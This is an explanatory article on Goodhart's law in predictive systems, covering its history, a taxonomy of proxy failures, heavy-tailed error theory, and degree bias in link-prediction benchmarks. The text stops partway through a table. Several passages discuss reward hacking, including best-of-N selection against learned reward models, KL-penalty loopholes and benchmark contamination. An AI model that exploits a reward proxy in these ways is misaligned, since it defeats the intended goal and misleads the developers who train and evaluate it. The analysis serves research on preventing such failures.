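# Goodhart's law in predictive systems: when degree or popularity replaces the intended target

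## Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control something. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and writers on management, education and machine learning now apply it to almost any number that stands in for something harder to measure. A common example in predictive systems is a count of how many times people have linked, mentioned, chosen or recorded an item.

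Suppose a library catalogue sorts results by number of loans, and a reader searches for "salt mining in Poland". The first three results are a bestselling world history of salt with a few pages on Poland, a travel guide to Kraków and a novel set in a mine. The only scholarly book on the subject, which nine people have borrowed in twenty years, is on the fourth page, where hardly anybody looks. The catalogue is working as intended, and the librarians had good reason to sort by loans, because loans do go along with usefulness across the whole collection. But for this search, sorting by loans ranks the best-known books above the relevant one.

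### Terms

The *target* is the quantity that the users of a system want to predict or increase. In the library, it is whether a book answers the reader's question. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the target because they have seen the two correlate, as loans do with usefulness. A *predictive system* is any procedure that turns recorded data into scores or rankings for cases whose true answer its users do not yet know. The sorted catalogue is among the simplest such systems. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a procedure favours high values of the proxy. A catalogue that shows the top ten of ten thousand books applies more pressure than one that shows the top five thousand.

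Much of the data takes the form of a network of items and the links between them, such as readers and the books they borrowed, or genes and the diseases in which researchers have implicated them. An item's *degree* is the number of recorded links it has. If Aᵢⱼ = 1 when someone has recorded a link between items i and j, and 0 otherwise, then the degree of i is kᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ. A 0 may mean that there is no link or that nobody has looked for one. A *hub* is an item whose degree is far above that of most others. *Popularity* is a similar but looser, everyday term for how many people have chosen, cited or talked about something. "Degree-popularity proxy" is a descriptive label for any such count used in place of relevance, truth or quality.

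Researchers often judge a ranking by its *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two true cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the true case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the AUC covers the whole ranking, it can be high even when the top results are poor. If the one relevant book in a catalogue ranks below 100 irrelevant books and above 9,900 others, the AUC is 0.99, but a reader who looks at only the first ten results won't see the book.

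### A remark in Sydney

Charles Goodhart is a British economist who worked on domestic monetary policy at the Bank of England from 1968. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. Goodhart (1984) called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

Other countries had the same problem as Britain, according to Goodhart's first-person account in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting the growth of the money stock, which they thought they could manage. The money stock can be defined in several ways, and each country picked the definition that had so far shown the most stable relationship with total incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart grants that the oil shock, the property boom and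 bust and the swings in interest rates of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the central banks had chosen.

Goodhart proposed "Goodhart's Law" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The bank lists two of his papers among those from the conference. He meant the law as a joke and says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

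Goodhart explains the pattern he noticed by changes in behaviour. A target gives people a reason to adjust their conduct to meet it, and gives the authorities a reason to ignore the adjustment, since meeting the target counts as a success. But some of the pattern could have arisen even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Choosing the measure that best fit past data partly selects for luck, which does not carry over to new data. We cannot separate the two explanations using the monetary record as Goodhart describes it.

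Even a real correlation can fail in this way. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices a correlation between sales of wedding rings and births a year or so later, and tries to slow population growth by restricting ring sales. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. Steele also compares the law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy cannot forecast the results of another if people's behaviour depends on the policy. Lucas offered forecasters a remedy, building people's likely reactions into the model, but Goodhart's one-sentence law did not include one.

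Most people now know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article on the spread of audit in British universities. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* notes that it concerned examination performance. Strathern was restating Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

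### Campbell's law and the question of priority

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, formulated a similar law around the same time. He held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the processes it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests might well be valuable indicators of attainment under normal teaching, but that they lost this value when the score became the goal.

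There is some dispute over whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. Jeffery Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell did, since versions of his law go back to 1969. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, agrees that Campbell seems to have been first and treats the two discoveries as independent. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say only that Campbell was "arguably" first. Others had the idea too. In an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), researchers who had collected descriptions of the phenomenon from many fields said that it had acquired many names.

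For predictive systems, the difference in content between Campbell's law and Goodhart's law matters more than their dates. Manheim reads Campbell as concerned with people who exploit a metric, whereas Goodhart was concerned with inference breaking down when the rules of a system change. Genes cannot manipulate their own ranking, so Campbell's law does little to explain why a ranking of genes goes wrong, unless the scientists who compile the records are responding to the ranking.

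### What the popular version leaves out

Goodhart spoke of a *regularity*, which relates two quantities, such as the money stock and inflation, while Strathern's sentence mentions only the measure. (It also uses "target" for the number that officials have to hit. In prediction, that number is called the proxy, and the target is what they actually wanted.) The economics writer Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that the shortened version is false of many measures. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure. A campaign to eliminate smallpox can count infections and aim for zero. In both cases the number measures the goal directly, so the law's concern about a correlation breaking down doesn't apply. Davies concludes that the law is a warning against aiming at something related to what one cares about when one could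 aim at the thing itself.

This seems right as a reading of Goodhart, though the smallpox example is less safe than it looks. A health ministry counts *reported* infections. If it punishes districts for high numbers, they may report fewer infections than they have, making the count less accurate. Builders of predictive systems also can't always follow Davies's advice, because they often use prediction when they cannot observe the target in time.

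Machine learning researchers now use a version of Goodhart's law that keeps his two quantities but drops the policymaker. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms: selecting for noise, leaving the range where the correlation held, acting on something that is not a cause, and gaming by others. They acknowledge that these categories do not match what earlier authors discussed. Collapse is also not inevitable. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, starts from attempts to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from those where it does harm, which presupposes that harm does not always follow.

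### Where selection enters a predictive system

A central bank chooses a monetary target openly, whereas the people who build a predictive system choose proxies at several points, some of which hardly look like choices.

**Fitting.** A model contains adjustable numbers, and training changes them until the model's average error on recorded examples is as small as the procedure can make it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give the standard formula for that average:

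R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the information about example i, yᵢ is the recorded answer, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the recorded answer. In the library example, yᵢ is 1 if a given reader borrowed a given book and 0 if not, so the formula includes no measure of relevance.

Popularity easily enters a model trained to predict loans. Suppose the model has one adjustable number per book and no information about the reader, and let q be its predicted probability that a reader borrows a given book. If a fraction p of readers borrowed it, the average logarithmic loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives q = p. The best a model can do while ignoring the reader's question is therefore to reproduce each book's borrowing rate, and what it learns about the question reduces the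 loss further only if it improves on those predictions.

**Choosing among models.** Developers usually train many versions of a model, score each on a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test cases or a standing contest) and keep the winner. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two language models, was meant to be hard to train for. But Landgrebe and Smith report that, according to Singh and colleagues, some companies tested many private variants there and published only the best. The score alone can't show whether a variant won because its answers were better, because it had a lucky run, or because it happened to suit the site's voters.

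The recorded answers can also be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The share of flawed problems in the whole set may well be lower, since the model had trouble with the ones they examined. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, a strong sign that the answers had leaked into their training data. A developer who chooses the model with the highest score on such a test is therefore selecting partly for how well it memorized the answers.

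Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as a threshold, where the decision-maker sets a value c and keeps every state s whose proxy value M(s) is at least c. A search engine that shows ten results does this with c equal to the tenth-highest score. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where height and skill correlate, but among the very tallest people the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. Similarly, a proxy that ranks a whole collection fairly well can do a poor job of ranking the few items that people see.

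Acting on a model's results changes the books and the readers, unlike fitting a model, choosing one or cutting a list. If the library buys extra copies of the top-ranked titles and displays them by the door, their loans rise, and next year's ranking uses the higher loan counts. This is a *feedback loop*, a process in which a system's outputs change the counts from which it later learns.

People may also respond on purpose. Lenders have long used accounting ratios to estimate how likely a firm is to fail, so a firm that knows which ratios count has a reason to make them look better. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, modelled this problem for penalised regression, a family of methods that fit an equation to data while keeping its coefficients small. In their model, the training data are clean, but predictions become biased because people later manipulate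 the inputs, at a cost the modeller knows. For certain kinds of cost, one remedy they derive is to test each candidate set of coefficients on the training data, altered as people would have altered them had those coefficients been in use. This follows Lucas's solution, but it depends on knowing what manipulation costs.

### Why the proxy is so often a count

Cost is probably the most important reason for using a proxy. Manheim describes a common temptation, driven partly by cost, to measure what is easy rather than what represents the goal. His example is dietary fat. Total fat intake was simple to understand and the figures were readily available, so it guided people's behaviour even though different kinds of fat turned out to have different effects. Counts are even easier to obtain because they accumulate as a by-product of other work. A library logs its loans to get its books back, but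 somebody would have to ask readers to learn whether each book answered their question. A count also exists for every item from the first day, although for a new book it is an uninformative zero.

Counts also tend to be very unequal, and this makes them look like good predictors. A common rough pattern is Zipf's law, under which the second most popular item has half the count of the first, the third has a third, and so on. In a collection of 10,000 books that followed it exactly, the top 100 would account for

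(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 5.19 / 9.79 ≈ 53 per cent

of all loans. Provided tastes held steady, a system that offered every reader the same hundred titles would cover more than half of next year's borrowing without any information about who was asking or why.

A book may have many loans because it is good, old, cheap to stock in quantity, on a school syllabus, or was once reviewed in a newspaper. Because so many causes affect the loan count, it correlates with nearly anything a user might care about, including quality and importance, and a developer who tests it against a new target will usually find that it helps. For some targets, the count is a suitable measure. Past loans are one of the best guides to how many copies of a novel a librarian should order, because the target is demand and loans measure it almost directly.

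A book's relevance depends on the reader's question, but its loan count is the same whether the reader asks about Polish salt or Portuguese grammar. A system that relies on the count will tend to make *nonspecific predictions*, ones it would make whatever the question. These can look quite accurate when averaged over many readers, since most readers want well-known books. The errors mainly affect people looking for something obscure, who are the least likely to find it without help.

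## Four ways a proxy fails under selection

Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms come from an earlier forum post by Garrabrant, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses V for the target and U for the proxy. A single invented ranking can illustrate all four mechanisms.

Suppose a plant-health agency needs an adviser on a rare disease of olive trees. It has a database of 10,000 scientists, with links between those who have published together, and a program that gives each scientist a score U = V + E. V is the scientist's relevance to this disease, and E increases with the scientist's degree, which is their number of co-authors. The agency sees only U. The score includes E because the builders trained the program on past requests about many subjects, in which agencies had mostly consulted well-connected people.

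### One ranking, four failures

In *regressional Goodhart*, anyone who selects for a high U selects for a high V and also for a high E. The scientist at the top of the list probably knows a good deal about olive trees, and probably also has more co-authors than other people who know as much. How far to discount the score depends on how widely the two parts vary. Let V and E be independent and normal (bell-shaped), with mean zero and variances σV² and σE², and look for the number b that leaves V − bU uncorrelated with U:

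Cov(V − bU, U) = σV² − b(σV² + σE²) = 0, so b = σV² / (σV² + σE²).

For quantities that are jointly normal, zero correlation implies independence, so V − bU averages zero whatever the score. Write E[V | U = u] for the average relevance of scientists who score u (an E before a square bracket means an average, not the degree term). Then

E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σE²).

If relevance and the degree term have equal variance, a score of 4 predicts a relevance of 2, and the degree term accounts for the other 2. If the degree term has three times the variance of relevance, the same score predicts a relevance of 1.

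The agency should still take the top name. With both variances equal to 1, the top-ranked scientist out of 100 has an average relevance of about 1.8, and the top-ranked out of 10,000 has about 2.7. The most relevant of the 10,000 averages about 3.9, so the agency usually misses that person, but it finds more relevant scientists on average by searching a larger pool. Garrabrant calls this variant by far the most benign of the four and also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the target differ at all.

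*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when extreme values of the proxy come from conditions unlike those in which people observed the correlation. Among scientists with up to a hundred co-authors, a higher number may be a fair sign of a long and useful career. Somebody with 3,000 co-authors has probably signed a few papers from a particle-physics collaboration, so the number is no longer the same sign of a career. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime and distinguish it from model insufficiency, where one relationship holds throughout but the fitted formula is too simple. For example, if the benefit of extra co-authors levels off at fifty, a straight line fitted to people with fewer than thirty will miss the levelling off.

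In a geometric version, Garrabrant draws many correlated normal pairs of U and V, discards every point outside a large circle, and selects the remaining point with the highest U. At first, drawing more points raises both its U and its V. Eventually the selected point lies near the spot on the circle where U is greatest and V is zero. By then the boundary determines the result and the correlation hardly matters.

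*Causal Goodhart* requires somebody to act on the proxy. Suppose knowing about the disease brings invitations to collaborate, so relevance causes degree. Picking people with many co-authors would then find some real experts. But if the agency runs a workshop that gives each candidate twenty new co-authors, their scores rise without anyone learning more about olives. Researchers have tried the same kind of intervention on a gene ranking by adding random links to a gene. Garrabrant's test for this variant is whether the failure disappears when one picks cases that already have a high proxy value instead of raising the value.

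Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene: the proxy itself, something on the path from target to proxy, and a shared cause of both. Intervening on a shared cause may well improve the target. For example, long-term funding could give every scientist more knowledge and more co-authors. The score would then be less useful for telling scientists apart, because funding had been one of the reasons knowledge and co-authorship went together.

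*Adversarial Goodhart* involves other people with goals of their own. Scientists who want the adviser's fee learn that the agency counts co-authors, so they add one another's names to their papers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect because the agency's own reward created the behaviour. The term comes from a story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's other main case, the outsider already had a goal. For example, a pesticide company might promote scientists who are both friendly to it and well connected. Friendliness and connections need not be correlated in the whole database, but the scientists the agency selects for their connections are then disproportionately friendly to the company.

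### Why the shape of the error matters

The advice to take the top name assumes a normal distribution. Whether it holds depends on the *tail* of the error, which is how quickly the chance of an error above x shrinks as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, by which a distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential function. A normal distribution is light-tailed, while a power law is heavy-tailed because the chance of exceeding x falls as a fixed power of 1/x, such as 1/x².

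If relevance V and the degree term E are independent and normal with variance 1, the likelihood of a relevance of v and a degree term of e is proportional to exp(−(v² + e²)/2). For a scientist with a score of 20, this is exp(−100) if the score is split evenly between the two and exp(−200) if it is made entirely of degree. A relevance of 10 and a score of 20 are both extremely rare, but given a score of 20, the even split is far more likely.

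Now suppose that E, the degree term, exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x of at least 1). To score 20, a scientist with a relevance of 4 needs a degree term of 16 instead of the 20 needed at a relevance of 0, which is about 1.6 times as likely. But a relevance of 4 is about 3,000 times less likely than a relevance of 0, so almost everyone who scores 20 does so through degree alone. Their average relevance is about 0.1, compared with about 10 when the error is normal and 0 for a scientist picked at random.

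Kwa and colleagues prove this in general for selection above a threshold t. They assume that V and the error are independent, that V has a finite mean, that the error is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and that V's tail is thinner than the error's by more than a factor of t. As t rises, the average target among the selected cases approaches the average over all cases. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though here it means only that extreme selection ends up no better than no selection. The average target instead rises without bound if V and the error are independent, V has no upper limit, and the error's tail is thin enough that the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of exceeding t.

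The paper is mainly about a safeguard used in training language models. Developers train a model to score highly on a learned *reward model*, a program that imitates human ratings, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where Q is the original distribution of outputs and P the new one. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under Q are heavy-tailed, some P has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a P makes very high scores slightly more common. For example, if the chance of a score above x is 1/x² under Q, raising the chance of a score above 10,000 to one in a thousand adds more than 10 to the average, with a divergence of only about 0.01. Training need not find such a P, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly looked light-tailed.

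These results depend on independence more than they may seem to. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. At every value of V, the proxy is unbiased and has no heavy tail. But only candidates with V between −1 and 1 have any error to raise their scores, so nearly all the candidates above a high enough threshold come from that group. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting average of V among them at 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because a higher V still helps within the group. Either way, the average stays bounded even though candidates with higher V exist.

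El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask a slightly different question: what is the correlation between proxy and target among the top fraction α of cases, as α shrinks? If the correlation there is near zero, they speak of a weak Goodhart's law, under which further selection is useless. If it is negative, the law is strong, and further selection does harm. Assuming that target and error are independent, they obtain these results:

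- With a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold and the average target stays on a plateau.
- With a normal target and a normal error, the correlation goes to zero very slowly.
- With the same evenly spread target and a power-law error of finite variance, the correlation at the top turns negative. The average target first rises, then falls back to where it would be with no selection.
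- With power laws for both, the heavier tail decides. If the target's is heavier, the correlation at the top approaches 1.

Their rule of thumb for power-law errors on a bounded target is that a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target over the whole population does not justify selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent. Safely selecting only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are not general, since in their example where both target and error follow power laws, the harm began at far stricter selection. They also construct a worst case in which the average target value falls without limit as selection tightens. In that case, the error has the same mean and variance at every value of the target, but its tail grows heavier as the target gets worse.

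In the normal case it seems odd to speak of failure at all, since the target keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign": the correlation among the selected cases vanishes while the target goes to its maximum. They reserve "strong" for a target that goes to its minimum, so a return to the average counts as weak on their definition. They also drop the assumption of independence. If a is the variance of the target, b that of the error and c their covariance, and a exceeds b, the average target above a high threshold m is close to

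m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Setting c = 0 recovers the regression formula. With a = 2 and b = 1, the fraction is 0.67 when c = 0 and 0.75 when c = −0.5. A moderate negative dependence therefore helps, because a good candidate tends to have an unfavourable error and so needs an even higher target value to reach the threshold.

Majka and El-Mhamdi combine heavy tails with dependence. They take an exponentially distributed target and a power-law error that tends to be largest when the target is small. Selection then drives the target to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what the danger of heavy tails alone would suggest.

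### Raw degree and its logarithm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mention scale-free networks, whose degrees roughly follow a power law, among the places where heavy tails are common. If a program adds raw degree to a score, it therefore adds a heavy-tailed error. Suppose 100 of the agency's 10,000 scientists know the olive disease (V = 1) and the rest do not (V = 0), and suppose the chance of having more than k co-authors is 1/k², whatever a scientist knows. One version of the program adds a tenth of the number of co-authors, and another adds 0.4 times its natural logarithm. The expected shares of real experts are:

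| Names the agency keeps | Score V + k/10 | Score V + 0.4 ln k |
|---|---|---|
| Top 182 | 55% | 55% |
| Top 26 | 4% | 60% |
| Top 1 | about 1% | 60% |

Both scores put all 100 experts in the top 182, but the one that uses raw degree fails higher in the ranking. It gives 1.5 to both an expert with five co-authors and an outsider with fifteen, and the few outsiders with more than twenty co-authors push nearly every expert out of the top 26. With a smaller weight on raw degree, the failure would start closer to the top, but the share of experts at the very top would still fall back to 1 per cent, the same as in a random draw.

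Using the logarithm of degree limits the damage, but how much depends heavily on its weight, w. The logarithm turns a power law into an exponential distribution: if the chance of a degree above k is k⁻ᵃ, the chance that ln k exceeds y is e⁻ᵃʸ. When the score includes w·ln k, an expert needs a smaller degree than an outsider to reach the same score. This multiplies the odds that a selected person is an expert by e^(a/w), however strict the selection. Here a = 2 and w = 0.4, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 148 to 99. With w = 1, the multiplier is only 7.4, and experts level off at about 7 per cent of those selected.

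Raw degree becomes a worse proxy as the database grows. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that the typical maximum of K draws from a power law grows as K^(1/a). With the numbers above, the best-connected of 10,000 scientists would typically have about 120 co-authors and the best-connected of a million about 1,200, while relevance still could not exceed 1.

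The program has to take the logarithm before it adds the two terms, because taking the logarithm of the finished score doesn't change the scientists' ranking. The calculation also depends on degree following a power law. If degree is log-normal, its logarithm is normal, and stricter selection keeps raising the share of experts. Compression is a mistake if the user cares about the large values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program whose builders compress profits into a fixed range, so it isn't rewarded for taking huge gains and losses into account.

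### How far to push a poor proxy

Recent formal work treats the amount of selection as something to set. *Best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one, is a convenient case because N measures the selection pressure. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a formula for the average target value of the winner. Let Q(s) be the average target value of answers at quantile s of the score, so that s = 0.99 marks the start of the top 1 per cent. An answer at quantile s beats the N − 1 others with probability s^(N−1), which gives

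average target = ∫₀¹ Q(s) · N s^(N−1) ds.

With N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent of the score distribution almost half the time. A defect confined to that 1 per cent can therefore dominate the results while barely changing the AUC. The formula also implies that the target can fall as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere.

Gui and colleagues prove that, for a target with an upper limit and an independent error, the tail of the error distribution determines how the target behaves under selection. With normal error, the target approaches its maximum. With Laplace error (a two-sided exponential), it reaches a plateau, like the 60 per cent in the table. With power-law or log-normal error, it returns to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical work with log-normal error suggested a rise, a fall and then a second, higher rise, but if the theorem is right, the second rise cannot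 last.

Uneven noise can do more harm than heavy tails. If the error is normally distributed but varies most among candidates with a low target value, best-of-N can do worse than random choice. In the agency's database, this would happen if people who know nothing about olives came from fields with very different co-authorship habits, while olive specialists all had similar numbers of co-authors.

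Outside simulations, Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer, and in four of those six, selecting harder clearly did harm. But a curve that is still rising may later fall. In their simulations, a mildly heavy-tailed error showed no downturn at N = 512, although the theorem implies that one must come eventually.

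*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the target can change as selection strengthens: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. For the case where the target rises and then falls, the paper defines a "hacking threshold", the point beyond which more selection distorts the output and brings no gain. Under the paper's conditions the curve has a single peak, so an algorithm can search for the threshold.

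Other results give guarantees for limited selection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n, with a cap on n, avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart behaviour if the chance of a reward above x falls at least about as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. That covers many heavy tails but not power laws, so the guarantee doesn't extend to raw degree. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes a known correlation r between proxy and target under a reference behaviour. The true improvement is then at least r times the average proxy reward, minus √(1 − r²) times a term that grows with the distance from the reference behaviour. At r = 0.9, √(1 − r²) is about 0.44. A small departure from the reference behaviour that gains a lot of proxy reward is therefore safe, but a large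 one may not be.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a highly capable AI agent that maximises a fixed proxy for its designer's preferences over outcomes. They prove that, for the result to be safe, the proxy must contain at least k/p bits of information about those preferences, where k grows as safe outcomes become rarer and p is the best average chance of bringing about any particular outcome. If k is 2 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least two million bits. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which is rarely true. A second theorem relaxes this assumption only for outcomes in known groups of equal value.

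They then prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information the designer can supply, there is a proxy and a positive level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The only condition is that some of those uninformed policies are sometimes better than others. A given proxy may not qualify, though, and the theorem doesn't specify how much pressure to use.

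In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can measure the tail of the error for a general-purpose AI system, because nobody can write down the system's true goal. They conclude that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance and should accept a limit on optimisation. They also regard the strong form of the law as a plausible default. That goes further than the theorems, which cover only particular families of distributions, and the rarity of failures in Gui and colleagues' data is some evidence against it. Their argument that developers cannot locate the breaking point is stronger, but it applies only where nobody can check results against the true target. Where people can check even a sample of cases, they can estimate the breaking point, as Gui and colleagues did by choosing a cap on N with half of their data and testing it on the other half.

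### Does selecting noise count?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum reply, objects that the regressional variant "isn't Goodhart". In the basketball example, if taller people are better players on average at every height, then height is an imperfect measure before anyone selects on it and no worse afterwards, so no regularity has collapsed. The critic would reserve Goodhart's name for failures beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation.

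The critic concedes that the correlation shrinks among tall people but treats this as a technicality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang base their definition on that shrinkage. For normal errors, the critic seems to have the stronger argument, because a law under which the target rises forever is hardly a warning. Majka and El-Mhamdi come close to admitting this when they use the word "benign".

But the objection holds only if a higher proxy value always predicts a higher target value, and the agency's raw-degree score is a counterexample. It fits the regressional model, in which the proxy U is the sum of the target V and an independent error E, with no change of regime, intervention or cheating. Yet the share of experts drops from 55 per cent to about 1 per cent as selection tightens, so the score stops being a good measure. According to Gui and colleagues, a higher score never predicts a lower target,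 whatever the target's distribution, if the logarithm of the error's density curves downward everywhere, as it does for normal error. There is no such guarantee for heavy-tailed errors, and Garrabrant's advice to choose the highest proxy value can then be wrong. It therefore makes sense to count the regressional variant as a Goodhart effect when the error is heavy-tailed and selection is strong enough that higher scores predict lower target values.

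The same critic finds the adversarial variant too broad. The other variants are statistical patterns, but this one is defined by the presence of agents and covers anything from a badly drawn tax band to executives who falsify earnings. Manheim agreed in a comment below the post that this category had always been less clear than the others. He pointed to his later work, in which he argues that every multi-agent failure is also a single-agent failure, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On that view, the adversarial label describes who caused the damage, and one of the other labels describes its form. For example, scientists who trade co-authorships are manipulating the proxy, which is the causal variant, and they may also produce degrees far outside the usual range. Garrabrant nonetheless thinks adversarial behaviour was the main mechanism behind the original law, and Goodhart's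 own explanation, that people adjust their conduct to a target, supports him. That is a reason to keep the category, even if the taxonomy would be tidier without it.

### Shortcuts learned from a bad test

A harder case is a model that does well on a test for the wrong reason. Suppose the agency's builders take known experts from a list of conference speakers and non-experts at random from the database. Speakers tend to have many co-authors, so the model can pass the test by counting co-authors, without using any information about olive trees.

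One can call this mismeasurement rather than Goodhart's law, because Goodhart, like Manheim and Garrabrant, requires that pressure on the proxy cause its relationship with the target to collapse. If the test never measured knowledge of the disease, there was no relationship to collapse, and the test would have been just as misleading if nobody had trained a program on it. Landgrebe and Smith describe a different case, in which a valid benchmark loses its validity as developers optimise for it and its scores stop tracking the ability in question.

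Maier and colleagues point out that a finite set of examples specifies the intended objective for only some of the possible inputs, so performance on those examples is a proxy for performance in the world. A vision model can learn to recognise insects by the foliage behind them, because the two usually appear together in photographs. Training selects on a proxy because it favours whichever program is easiest to reach among those that fit the examples. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise treat overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, and Garrabrant classes many examples of overfitting as extremal Goodhart.

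Both answers can be right, depending on what happens during training. The builders could save the program at several stages and check each version against a small set of scientists whose knowledge they have verified by other means. If early versions improve on both the test and the verified set, but later ones improve only on the test, a real relationship has broken down under optimisation, and stopping earlier would help. If test scores don't track results on the verified set at any stage, the test was bad from the start, and the builders need a new one. Gui and colleagues make a similar distinction in their data on code, where one reward model helped at N = 2 and did harm by N = 32, while three others did harm as soon as there was more than one candidate to choose from.

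## Link prediction tests that reward node degree

*Link prediction* means predicting which pairs of nodes with no recorded link in a network are, or will be, linked. Websites use it to suggest friends, and biologists use it to decide which pairs of proteins to test for an interaction. Researchers have proposed many general-purpose methods and mostly compare them with one kind of test. Choosing methods by their scores on that test favors those that predict well from degree, because degree accounts for much of what the score measures when testers draw the test pairs in the usual way.

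### The standard test

The test needs only a network with recorded links, and it has four steps:

1. Hide some of the links, often a fifth of them, chosen at random. These are the true cases.
2. Draw the same number of pairs at random from those with no recorded link. Each is a *negative example*, a pair that the test treats as unlinked.
3. Show the method the rest of the network and let it score every pair in both groups.
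4. Compute the AUC of the scores.

The two sampled groups differ in how well connected their members are, and a method can exploit that difference without learning which items belong together. Both samples still look fair because each represents the group it comes from.

The *preferential-attachment score* does exactly this. It multiplies the two degrees:

s(i, j) = kᵢ · kⱼ

The preferential attachment score is named after a theory of how networks grow, in which new links go to items in proportion to the links they already have. The score is a *degree-only baseline*, meaning it uses only the number of links each item has, so it shows how much of a method's result is explained by degree.

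### Why hidden links lead to hubs

Let p(k) be the share of items with degree k, and ⟨k⟩ the average degree. Every link has two ends. In a network of N items, those with degree k number N·p(k) and hold k ends each, out of N⟨k⟩ ends in all. If the tester picks a link at random and looks at one of its ends, the chance of finding an item of degree k is therefore

p_pos(k) = k · p(k) / ⟨k⟩.

An item in a random pair has degree k with probability of about p(k), while an item at the end of a random link has degree k with probability proportional to k p(k). The extra factor of k also explains why people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do.

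Consider a network of 100 items, in which ten hubs have ten links each and the other ninety items have one link each. The hubs hold 100 of the 190 link ends, or 53 per cent, but they make up only 10 per cent of the items in random pairs. If the two ends of a pair are independent, the test looks like this to the degree product:

| Pair | Degree product | Share of hidden links | Share of random pairs | Random pairs it outscores (ties count half) |
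|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hubs | 100 | 28% | 1% | 99.5% |
| Hub and ordinary item | 10 | 50% | 18% | 90% |
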